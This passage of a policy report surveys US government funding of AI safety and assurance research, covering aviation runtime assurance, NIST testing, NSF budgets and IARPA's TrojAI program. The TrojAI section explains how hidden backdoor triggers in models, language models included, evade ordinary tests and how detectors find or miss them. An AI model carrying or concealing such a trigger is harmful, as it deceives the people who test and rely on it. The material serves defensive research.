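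The restrictions on people are stricter. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as technical leads, but they need approval before the pitch stage. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and two identity documents. These rules fit a wider tightening of security. In January 2026, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced new measures against foreign influence and theft in research the department funds. AI laboratories at American universities depend heavily on foreign students and staff, so some strong groups may decide a one-year project is not worth the trouble.

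The most serious concern is the companies' influence, because a company that helps design the tests for its own products has a reason to prefer tests it will pass. The companies helped write the challenges, and they belong to the forum that will choose and manage the projects. DARPA warned universities that company representatives might read their responses to the June request. On its program page, DARPA tells companies that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI.

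In earlier programs, NSF did not let Amazon or the SLES donors help choose projects. AI Forge cannot exclude the companies as fully, because they own the models and know more than anyone about how those models fail. It could still publish the names of the council's members and bar company representatives from voting on projects that would test their own products. If the council consists only of government officials, much of the concern about company influence will disappear, but the companies will still have helped decide which questions the researchers may ask.

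## What do the testing and certification agencies fund?

Agencies that certify or test machines fund research on what evidence would justify approving a system with a learned component. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and the Air Force study ways to assure such components or keep them within safe limits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, funded methods for finding hidden sabotage in AI models.

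### Why a trained network doesn't fit the rules

Under DO-178C, the standard the FAA accepts for aircraft software, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also follow the links backward to find code that serves no requirement.

Suppose an airliner must warn its pilots when it is more than 10 meters off the runway's centerline and less than 60 meters above the ground. One line of code checks both conditions. For the most critical software, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Here that takes three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

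Suppose a neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance from the centerline, and its estimate must be accurate to within 2 meters. Nobody can point to the part of the network that handles worn paint or a wet surface, because training adjusts all the parameters together. Testing every line of code doesn't help either, because the program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions. A single photograph can run every line, even if the network does badly on the next one.

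According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training examples take the place of a written specification for a learned component. A reviewer can more easily notice that snow is missing from a list of requirements than from a collection of 100,000 runway photographs.

The required failure rates make the problem harder. The National Academies, a private institution that advises the government, contrast a network's 97.0% accuracy on a standard set of photographs with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly demand. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure, from a 2019 paper, is per picture, whereas aviation authorities usually count catastrophic failures per flight hour, and one misread picture does not necessarily cause an accident.

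Even so, testing alone can't close the gap. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need three billion flight hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. Combining components helps only if they fail for different reasons. Six components that each fail 3% of the time would all fail together with probability

0.03^6 ≈ 0.0000000007

if their failures were independent. Six cameras in the same fog would not come close to that figure.

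### The FAA's roadmap and NASA's flight tests

An FAA advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency start work on AI assurance. The FAA hired a chief adviser on AI that June and began writing a roadmap in May 2023 (Pham 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). It published the first version, *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, in 2024.

The FAA acknowledges that aviation has no method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance says UAS could help shape policy*. The roadmap sets principles and priorities for developing one. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* lists seven principles, including using existing civil aviation processes. This lets the FAA build on decades of experience, but those processes normally assume that a designer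 can explain every part of a design. It is still undecided what the runway network's developers should provide instead of that explanation.

The FAA has also worked with NASA on a longer-term plan called "Autonomy V&V Vision 2045", according to *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* (Pham, 2023). V&V, or verification and validation, means checking that engineers built a system correctly and that it does what its users need.

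NASA has flight-tested several safety functions based on runtime assurance. Ancel (2024) describes flights with software that detects hazards and estimates risks such as loss of control. The researchers first checked whether the software could reduce risk when several hazards arose, and in later tests they let it steer the aircraft away from danger. These flights provide evidence about the safeguards but do not establish how well a learned component would behave when paired with them.

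This research grew out of systems that keep fighter jets from hitting the ground. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* traces NASA's part in it from F-16 experiments in the 1980s to small drones and light aircraft. The software predicts possible escape paths, compares them with the threat and determines whether the aircraft has to evade. NASA has since studied using several monitors at once. Engineers must decide which monitor takes priority, since one may command a climb to avoid a hill while another commands a descent to avoid an airplane.

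The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System contains no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The system waits until after a human pilot would have acted, so that it rarely disrupts a mission. The same method could serve as a safeguard when a neural network flies in place of the pilot.

### Runtime assurance in the Air Force

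The Air Force Research Laboratory has worked on this idea for years. Kerianne Hobbs, who leads its work on safe autonomy, has studied automated refueling and collision avoidance since 2011, according to Castrejon of the laboratory's public affairs office. Her group has also studied how training with a safety monitor from the start affects an AI pilot.

For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation. They compared four kinds of runtime assurance with none, and repeated each combination from ten random starting points. They tested each controller 100 times, with runtime assurance on and off.

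They concluded that training with a monitor always risks making the controller depend on it. A drone that is stopped safely every time it speeds toward a wall may never learn to slow down. That weakens the case for two layers of protection, because such a drone crashes whenever the monitor fails.

Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning. In some, the safe method had easier starting conditions or was the only method tuned. When the researchers corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Agencies that fund this research therefore have good reason to pay for independent comparisons.

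Testing on real aircraft requires more caution. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a plan to test a neural-network autopilot as the wingman in a two-aircraft formation. The lead aircraft can be simulated, which saves money and removes the risk of a collision. A human safety pilot stays ready to take over. Some tests replace the network with a scripted controller so that engineers can trigger the monitor on purpose, because a well-trained network might seldom trigger it.

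In September 2024, a related system flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can also fly under AI control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests over five flights, conducted with the Air Force Test Pilot School. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break its limits.

Their system, Guardrails, doesn't switch abruptly to a fallback controller as the Simplex architecture does. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a fallback maneuver, here a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin m along that path. It then combines the two commands:

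command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

λ = e^(−βm)

The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. With m in feet and a made-up β of 0.005, the fallback's share λ is under 1% at a margin of 1,000 feet, about 37% at 200 feet and 100% at zero. The pilot feels a gradual change and gets control back after turning away from the limit.

In one test, the system had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb above that range and then descend below it, but the aircraft stayed within it. In another, the limit was 4 g, or four times the normal force of gravity. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the aircraft exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.

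Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but the small overshoot matters for certification. In their mathematical model, the force on the aircraft cannot overshoot if the computer keeps its commands within the limit. The model treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind, and the force on the real jet did overshoot. Engineers can allow for such errors by setting the software's limit below the true one, but they can determine how large the allowance should be only through flight tests.

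The flights are strong evidence that this kind of guard can work on a fast aircraft. They don't solve the runway network's problem, because Guardrails needs accurate information about the aircraft's position. A monitor could compare the network's estimate with satellite navigation or a radio landing beam and abandon the landing if they disagree. But airlines would want a camera most where those signals are missing or jammed, and there the monitor would have nothing to compare the estimate with.

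### The National Academies' research agenda

Open Philanthropy, the main private backer of NSF's SLES program, also paid for the National Academies' study. The study committee, chaired by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, included researchers from universities, IBM and Microsoft. It considered physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, and left out chatbots and computer security.

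The committee found that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. Machine learning researchers mostly study how a component performs in isolation, while safety engineers want to trace how its failure would affect the whole machine. The committee believes that closing this gap requires a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields, and learned components that keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they are meant for.

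The National Academies list ten gaps in research. The examples in the table apply them to the runway network.

| Research needed | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools for specifying and collecting training data | A list of the weather, light and markings the photographs must cover |
| Benchmark data and tasks for safety-critical uses | A shared set of difficult landings |
| Learning methods based on safety-critical scenarios | Training to meet an error limit in fog as well as on average |
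| Ways to prevent or detect misleading correlations | Checking whether the network relies on the grass beside the runway |
| Explanations that work for large models | Tracing a wrong estimate to particular training pictures |
| Ways to represent uncertainty in complex outputs | One region of uncertainty for all four corners of the runway |
| Ways to calibrate that uncertainty | Checking that the region contains the true corners as often as claimed |
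| Verification that scales, and alternatives to scaling | Evidence that covers realistic changes in light |
| Evaluation over a system's whole life | Retesting after an airline replaces the camera |
| Measures and limits for particular tasks | A separate error limit for night landings |

Several of these overlap with projects SLES already funded, including work on unfamiliar inputs and statistical limits on error. The committee's emphasis on data is more distinctive. If examples serve as the specification, engineers need to state how many examples they require and how those should vary, much as they write requirements for ordinary software.

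The committee also identified a limit on detectors of unfamiliar inputs that research may not remove. A detector works only if the training data varies in the same ways as the unfamiliar inputs it will meet, and nobody can check that before the system enters service. If every training photograph shows a dry runway, the network may never learn the features that would distinguish a flooded one. The committee therefore wants systems to detect new conditions in use, collect data about them and retrain. Each time an aircraft's system was retrained, someone would have to decide how much of the approval process to repeat.

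### What NIST and CAISI measure

NIST helps fund the TRAILS institute's research on trust in AI. It also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, works with companies to test their models.

Some of CAISI's tests measure what large models can do in areas such as hacking. An official deciding whether to approve the runway network needs to know instead how often it fails in stated conditions. The National Academies called the institute's early work on standards an important first step, but found that general guidance alone could not meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems.

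NIST has also tested research that another agency funded. For IARPA's TrojAI program, NIST built collections of sabotaged models and ran other teams' detectors on them, with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

### TrojAI: searching models for hidden sabotage

A trojan is a backdoor that activates when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker could train the runway network to report that the aircraft is on the centerline whenever a yellow square appears beside the runway, and to work normally otherwise. Ordinary test pictures would not contain the square, so the network could pass every test.

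IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. At first, teams had to decide whether a finished model contained a trojan, usually without access to its original training data. A 2022 extension added the task of removing trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of test rounds that broadened as AI changed.

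| Period | Examples of what the teams tested |
|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Models that classify images, judge the sentiment of text or answer questions |
| 2022–2023 | Models that find objects in pictures, detect malicious PDF files or learn by trial and error |
| 2024 | Models that recognize malicious network traffic, and large language models |
| June and October 2024 | Removing trojans from image classifiers (June) and language models (October) |

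For each round, NIST released some example models and kept others secret. Teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it on computers with no internet connection. NIST also kept a second hidden set to check whether teams had used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the first. In some later rounds, NIST released just one clean and one sabotaged example, which was closer to what a buyer of a suspicious model might have.

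NIST also had to change how it scored the detectors. Its first measure penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities. NIST later adopted the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen sabotaged model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

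Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best among the detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that would set off the hidden behavior. It takes more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on the larger models in later rounds.

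Some detectors did very well in official tests but much worse elsewhere. In one 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams each scored a perfect 1. Researchers then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the weakest result was about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, the typical score fell by less than 0.05. But a trigger that works only occasionally may be enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

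Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce "natural trojans", such as a network that identifies cows by the grass behind them. Detectors sometimes flagged these clean models as sabotaged. Such a flag is a false alarm for a security investigator, but it may be useful to a safety engineer, because a runway network that relies on the surrounding grass is dangerous even if nobody intended the flaw.

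Removing a trojan without damaging the model remains unsolved. NIST scored attempts with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trojan's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

Suppose a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 95% to 10% and the model's normal accuracy from 90% to 85%. The fidelity is

(85/95) × (85/90) ≈ 0.85

A repair that removed the trojan completely but cut accuracy from 90% to 76% would earn almost the same score. A single score makes it easy to rank teams, but an airline and an intelligence agency would probably choose different repairs.

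The program produced public collections of sabotaged models that other researchers can use. It did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters or systems that act as agents, so it did not produce a dependable way to show that today's largest models are free of sabotage. Reese and colleagues write that other programs at DARPA and IARPA are looking to continue the work. AI Forge already covers part of the subject through its challenge on poisoned training data.

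### Has the research changed a certification rule?

Research on runtime assurance has made its way into an industry standard, ASTM F3269-21. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes the standard and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for the method. ASTM is a private organization, so manufacturers have to follow the standard only if a regulator or contract requires it.

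For military aircraft, researchers have looked for ways to satisfy the existing airworthiness criteria. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), a paper written with the Air Force Research Laboratory, examines two sections of the military's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. It identifies two criteria that a complex neural controller could not easily meet. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of how software might contribute to hazards, and 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all of a system's functions.

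In the proposed assurance case, engineers would verify a filter that checks every command from the network, so they would need to prove much less about the network itself. The evidence would include reviewed safety limits, tested models of the aircraft and a proof that the filter passes only safe commands. This would meet criterion 14.3.3 only for the hazards that the filter covers. A filter that enforces a minimum altitude, for example, would not stop the network from wasting fuel. The proposal shows how an official might accept a learned controller under the handbook, but it doesn't change the handbook.

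The FAA's roadmap is also a plan, not a rule. In a follow-up policy statement expected in late 2024, the agency planned to tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early, according to Urban Air Mobility News. It also planned to be directly involved in AI projects because they are new or unusual. Under that approach, the runway network's developers would have to agree with the FAA on what evidence would be enough before they could know what to test.

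## How much money is there, and how stable is it?

No federal account shows how much the government spends on AI safety research, so any total depends on what it includes. Programs whose stated purpose is safety cost roughly $40 million a year, about 1% of what the government spends on AI research and development. Adding security, fairness and formal methods raises the share to about 10%. Congress has so far protected NSF, the main civilian funder, from deep cuts. But in 2025 NSF stopped many grants it had already awarded.

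### The missing budget line

The most complete accounts come from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), through which two dozen agencies report their spending on computing research to Congress. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) sorts this research into 12 categories, which include AI, cybersecurity, robotics and software quality but not AI safety.

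The AI category has a focus area called "security and resilience of AI systems", which includes research on making systems easier to interpret, control and steer. This is close to AI Forge's subject matter. But agencies report their funding by category, not by focus area, so nobody can tell how much goes to this work.

Suppose NSF gives $1 million to a team that wants to prove a campus shuttle will always brake in time. NSF might report the whole sum under "networked physical systems" and also count $400,000 of it as AI research. Its accounts would not label any of the money as safety research, even though the grant's title would include the word "safety".

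NITRD therefore publishes two AI figures, one for research that is mainly about AI and one for the AI-related parts of other categories. Together they give the government's total.

| | FY2024, actual | FY2025, estimated | FY2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mainly about AI | $2,237.0 million | $2,357.4 million | $1,834.0 million |
| AI-related parts of other categories | $1,674.3 million | $1,833.9 million | $988.8 million |
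| Total | $3,911.3 million | $4,191.3 million | $2,822.8 million |

The FY2025 column is the best basis for calculating shares, because the FY2026 column shows the president's request, and Congress has since given NSF far more. Federal research and development funding totaled an estimated $192.2 billion in FY2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), so AI made up about 2.2% of it.

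Even these totals are incomplete. IARPA, which funded the TrojAI program on sabotaged models, belongs to NITRD but has no row in the tables.

### A narrow count and a wide one

A narrow count includes only programs created to make AI safe or to assure that it works as intended. In late 2026, three such programs had public funding figures, but converting two of those figures to yearly amounts requires an assumption.

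| Program | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | $40 million spread over two years | $20 million |
| CAISI | Current budget | $11 million |
| CLARA | Ten teams at the $2 million maximum, over two years | $10 million |
| Total | | $41 million |

Set against the FY2025 total for AI, that is

41 / 4,191.3 ≈ 1.0%

The figure leaves out DARPA's other assurance programs and the Air Force's work on runtime assurance. If those cost another $40 million a year, the share would still be only about 2%. A stricter count might exclude CAISI. NIST (2026) proposes to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in FY2027, but cites faster innovation and American dominance of the AI market as the reasons.

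For a wide count, the AI-related parts of three other NITRD categories are the natural additions.

| Item | FY2025 |
|---|---|
| Narrow count | $41.0 million |
| AI-related cybersecurity and privacy | $199.9 million |
| AI-related software quality | $95.9 million |
| AI-related networked physical systems | $62.9 million |
| Formal Methods in the Field | $10.5 million |
| TRAILS, at $20 million over five years | $4.0 million |
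| Total | $414.2 million |

This wide count comes to 9.9% of federal AI research funding. That share is generous because it includes every AI-related dollar in those categories, even money for using AI to catch hackers, and may count some formal-methods grants twice. The National Institutes of Health reported $73.5 million of the software-quality figure, and ARPA-H, a health research agency, reported $65.9 million of the cybersecurity figure. Much of that money probably pays for dependable medical software and protecting patients' data. Without those two sums, the share falls to 6.6%. However, the count misses any safety project that an agency filed under AI in general.

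The categories in the wide count are also more exposed to cuts than AI as a whole. The president's FY2026 request would have cut total AI research funding by 33% from the year before, but funding for the AI-related parts of cybersecurity, software quality and networked physical systems would have fallen by 63%, from $358.7 million to $132.3 million.

Few estimates of safety's share of AI research have been published, and they measure different things. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, said at a conference in September 2019 that less than 1% of AI research money went to defending AI systems against attack (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). His remark concerned only security against three kinds of attack, the report of it gives no method, and it predates most of the programs described here. In 2024, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used software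 to classify research papers by subject and put safety at about 2% of all AI research. That is a share of papers worldwide, which may differ from the share of money because a paper on theory can cost far less than one that needs a test track.

### SLES beside the rest of NSF's AI spending

NSF and NITRD count NSF's AI spending differently. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's FY2026 budget request, puts it at $635.65 million for FY2024. The NITRD tables put it at $550.0 million for the same year counting only research mainly about AI, or $824.9 million including the AI-related parts of other categories.

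The $10 million planned for SLES in FY2024 was 1.6% of NSF's AI spending that year by NSF's own count, and 1.2% by the larger NITRD count. If NSF spent about as much on AI in FY2023, the full $20 million was the same share of its AI spending over the two years. If the $20 million included the $5 million from private donors, the federal part was about 1.2% by NSF's count.

Funding can appear to rise or fall depending on which accounts are used. Between FY2024 and the FY2026 request, NSF's own AI figure rises by 3%, to $655.23 million. In the NITRD tables, the same request cuts NSF's AI research by 37%, to $516.7 million.

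### What other funders spend

Open Philanthropy's funding alone is on the scale of the narrow federal count. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to award about $40 million within five months. It could move that quickly because it doesn't need an appropriation. It could also pay for research on deceptive AI systems without first showing a military or commercial use, though its priorities depend largely on one couple's fortune.

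British funding is a closer comparison because it is also public. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, modelled partly on DARPA, budgeted £59 million (roughly $75 million) for a program called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple designed the program to put into practice the guaranteed safe AI proposal, of which he was the lead author. Its budget was nearly four times the amount planned for SLES, though Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of the US economy.

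AI companies probably spend more on safety than any of these funders, but what they disclose is hard to compare. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a research team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It did not give a dollar value, and it dissolved the team in May 2024. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists to announce a fund of just over $10 million for outside researchers, about the size of one round of SLES. As with the federal figures, it is also unclear what to count as safety spending. For example, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell.

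### Three years of budget requests

The president proposes a budget for NSF each year, but Congress decides. Since 2025 the two have been very far apart.

| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.2 billion (Biden) | Enacted $9.06 billion |
| 2026 | $3.90 billion (Trump) | Enacted about $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion (Trump) | Stopgap funding until December 11, 2026 |

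The FY2025 figure overstates what NSF received. Congress labelled $234 million of it, meant for building large research facilities, as emergency spending, and President Trump then cancelled that money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). That left about $8.83 billion. AIMBE (2026), a body of medical and biological engineers, puts FY2026 funding at $8.75 billion, which is a cut of less than 1%.

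For FY2026, the House committee proposed $7.0 billion for NSF and the Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion. Congress settled much nearer the Senate's figure. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) finds the same pattern over 20 years. It argues that NSF's standing within the executive branch collapsed while the committees that write its budget kept defending it.

Both of Trump's budget requests prioritize AI. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reports that the first asked Congress to keep AI and quantum research at current levels while cutting "low priority areas of science". The second, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), asks for the same $655.23 million for AI. AI would then make up 17% of NSF's regular budget, up from 7% in FY2024.

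That protection would not have covered everyone who works on safe AI. The FY2026 request would have moved money from studying AI to using it in other sciences. It would have cut the computer science directorate's AI funding by 17%, while raising biology's from $20 million to $50 million and the geosciences' from about $2 million to $24 million.

Formal methods stood to lose far more. In FY2024 the computing directorate had $989.4 million, of which it counted $342.2 million as AI. The request cut the directorate to $346.3 million and its AI research to $284.5 million. What was left for every other subject in computing would have been

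346.3 − 284.5 = $61.8 million

compared with $647.2 million two years earlier, a cut of 90%. A specialist who proves conventional software correct would have been competing for that remainder, even though such proofs are what make a fallback controller trustworthy.

Research on accountability has a different problem, because the FY2027 request would close NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. Only continuing grants that match the administration's priorities would be transferred, and NSF gives behavioral and cognitive science as examples. A study of who is responsible when a car driven by an algorithm crashes might not qualify for transfer.

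Defense funding is not guaranteed to be stable either. In the FY2026 request, DARPA's funding for computing research grew from $1,363.0 million to $1,469.6 million, but all of the growth was in electronics. Its funding for AI research fell by a quarter, from $323.9 million to $241.8 million.

### Grants that stopped halfway

Researchers can no longer count on the money from a signed grant. In April 2025 NSF began terminating grants that it said no longer fit its priorities, many of them on diversity or misinformation, and within a few months it had ended more than 1,500. Its director also resigned in April.

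NSF also acted against whole universities. In May 2025 it terminated grants to Harvard as part of the administration's dispute with the university, and at the end of July it suspended about 300 grants to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), worth $108 million. On August 12 Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF to restore the UCLA grants, finding that the suspensions violated an order she had issued in June. On September 3 Judge Allison Burroughs reversed the cuts at Harvard, ruling them unlawful, and the administration appealed.

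Each university had a first-round SLES project on generative models, so both awards were at risk of being stopped. Only the individual award records can show whether NSF stopped either one, and for how long; the university-wide totals cannot. Neither project's subject was related to the disputes.

The courts may not always help so quickly. In a case about health research in August 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that researchers who want money from a terminated grant should generally sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for payment from the government. A judgment there might come long after a laboratory has let its staff go. In a three-year project with two doctoral students, a six-month funding gap can cause one student to leave and prevent the experiment from being run.

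According to AIMBE, NSF also made 21% fewer new awards in FY2025 (8,377 grants), although Congress had kept its budget level. An applicant's chances therefore depend on how NSF spends its budget as well as on the budget's size.

### What is still undecided for 2027

FY2027 began on October 1, 2026, without a budget. Congress passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level until December 11. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that senators, unlike the House, proposed a modest increase for NSF. On November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) issued its draft of the bill that covers NSF.

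By late November no regular spending bill had passed the Senate, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Democrats had won control of the next Congress, and some of them wanted another stopgap so that they could write the final bills themselves in 2027. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the negotiations as stalled and a December shutdown as increasingly possible. The last shutdown left NSF with a backlog that led it to loosen its review rules.

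Even a generous bill would not reserve money for AI safety. Congress usually gives NSF a sum for research as a whole and lets the agency make most of the choices among subjects, though it can add instructions in the statement that accompanies the law. The universities' main request for FY2027 is also for an overall sum. The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026), whose members would receive much of the money, wants $9.9 billion for NSF, 13% more than in FY2026.

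Two disputes over control of the money could matter as much as the total. The White House budget office wants new rules that would give political appointees more say over grants and stop grantees from spending money in ways that conflict with the administration's policies. The stopgap funding measure blocks these rules until at least December 11, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). Leading Democrats want the final bills to extend the block, and some Republican senators are also drafting protections for scientific grants.

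The other dispute concerns pocket rescissions. A president may ask Congress to cancel money and may hold it back while Congress considers the request. In a pocket rescission, he asks a few days before the money expires, so it lapses even if Congress never agrees. In September 2026 Trump tried this with $810 million, most of it for refugee assistance. Congress's auditors say the law does not allow it, the administration disagrees, and the Supreme Court let a $4.9 billion cancellation go ahead in 2025 without ruling on whether the method was lawful, as an earlier edition of Steptoe's newsletter explains. NSF's research money lasts two years, so the money at risk would be whatever NSF had not yet committed near the end of the second year.

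### New money since September

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. New federal money for AI followed in October, but most of it was for other purposes.

The $40 million for AI Forge, announced on October 8, is the main exception. By comparison, the Energy Department awarded $159 million to 12 projects that use AI in scientific research, including one on controlling particle accelerators. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* reports that this brought the department's first-year spending under the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for AI in science, to $434 million. That is about 11 times AI Forge's entire announced budget.

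On October 27, NSF offered existing grant holders up to $100,000 each to help school students enter a national AI competition, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026). This money does not fund any safety research now, though teaching students to build AI tools may eventually produce more safety researchers.

### Should the government spend more?

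Supporters of public funding point out that anyone can use the results. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that private capital cannot replace public investment in basic research. That argument is about science in general, but it applies well to verification software. Universities built the winning verifier in the 2026 competition, and a company has little reason to pay for a tool that helps its rivals equally. But AI companies also publish safety research, and NITRD says federal AI research should complement what industry already funds.

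The 2025 workshop's related argument that companies neglect safety is more convincing for some subjects than others. A company that sells chatbots has good reason to prevent embarrassing output, but almost no reason to study how an airliner's camera fails on a wet runway.

Whether public funding makes researchers more independent is harder to judge. A laboratory that depends on a company for its next contract may hesitate to publish a flaw in that company's model. But public money comes from politicians, and if the budget office's rules took effect, a team studying whether a medical program treats racial groups differently might feel freer with a company's grant than with one from NSF. Public funding gives researchers independence only as long as experts, not political appointees, choose the projects and grants survive a change of government.

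Critics say the present system is slow. NSF took eight months to get from the SLES solicitation to its first awards, and the largest projects then had up to four years to finish. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has called for fast, exploratory grants alongside longer support, according to FedScoop. NSF plans to try both, and also wants to test "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer get funding for an unusual proposal that the others would reject. Speed matters most for research on a model that its maker will replace within months, and less for work that does not go out of date, such as a proof about stopping distances.

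The shortage of computing power is a more serious objection. SCSP (2024), a think tank concerned with technological competition, observes that companies with large resources, such as OpenAI and Google, dominate the field. Suppose a laboratory rents eight AI chips at $3 an hour each. Running them all year costs

8 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $210,000

which is more than half of what the largest SLES grant provided per year, and the biggest models need thousands of chips. NSF has a partial answer in the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers computing time, and in its planned state and regional hubs, which should widen access. Neither opens a company's private model to outside study, and a larger grant wouldn't either.

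Companies are also better placed to act on what they find, since their engineers know the model and can change it the same week. This is a good reason to expect them to pay for making their own products safe, but not to let them be the only ones who decide how to measure safety.

The objections are strongest for research on the largest language models and weakest for robots, aircraft, formal methods and public tests, where a university team can do first-rate work with modest equipment. More public money would achieve the most in these last four areas. Doubling the narrow count would cost about $41 million a year, less than 0.5% of NSF's budget. Sustaining that funding would be harder than finding it. SLES lasted for two rounds, and a doctoral student takes about five years to train. Congress could direct NSF to spend a minimum amount on safety research each year, in the statement that already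 guides some of NSF's other programs, so that researchers could plan on another round.
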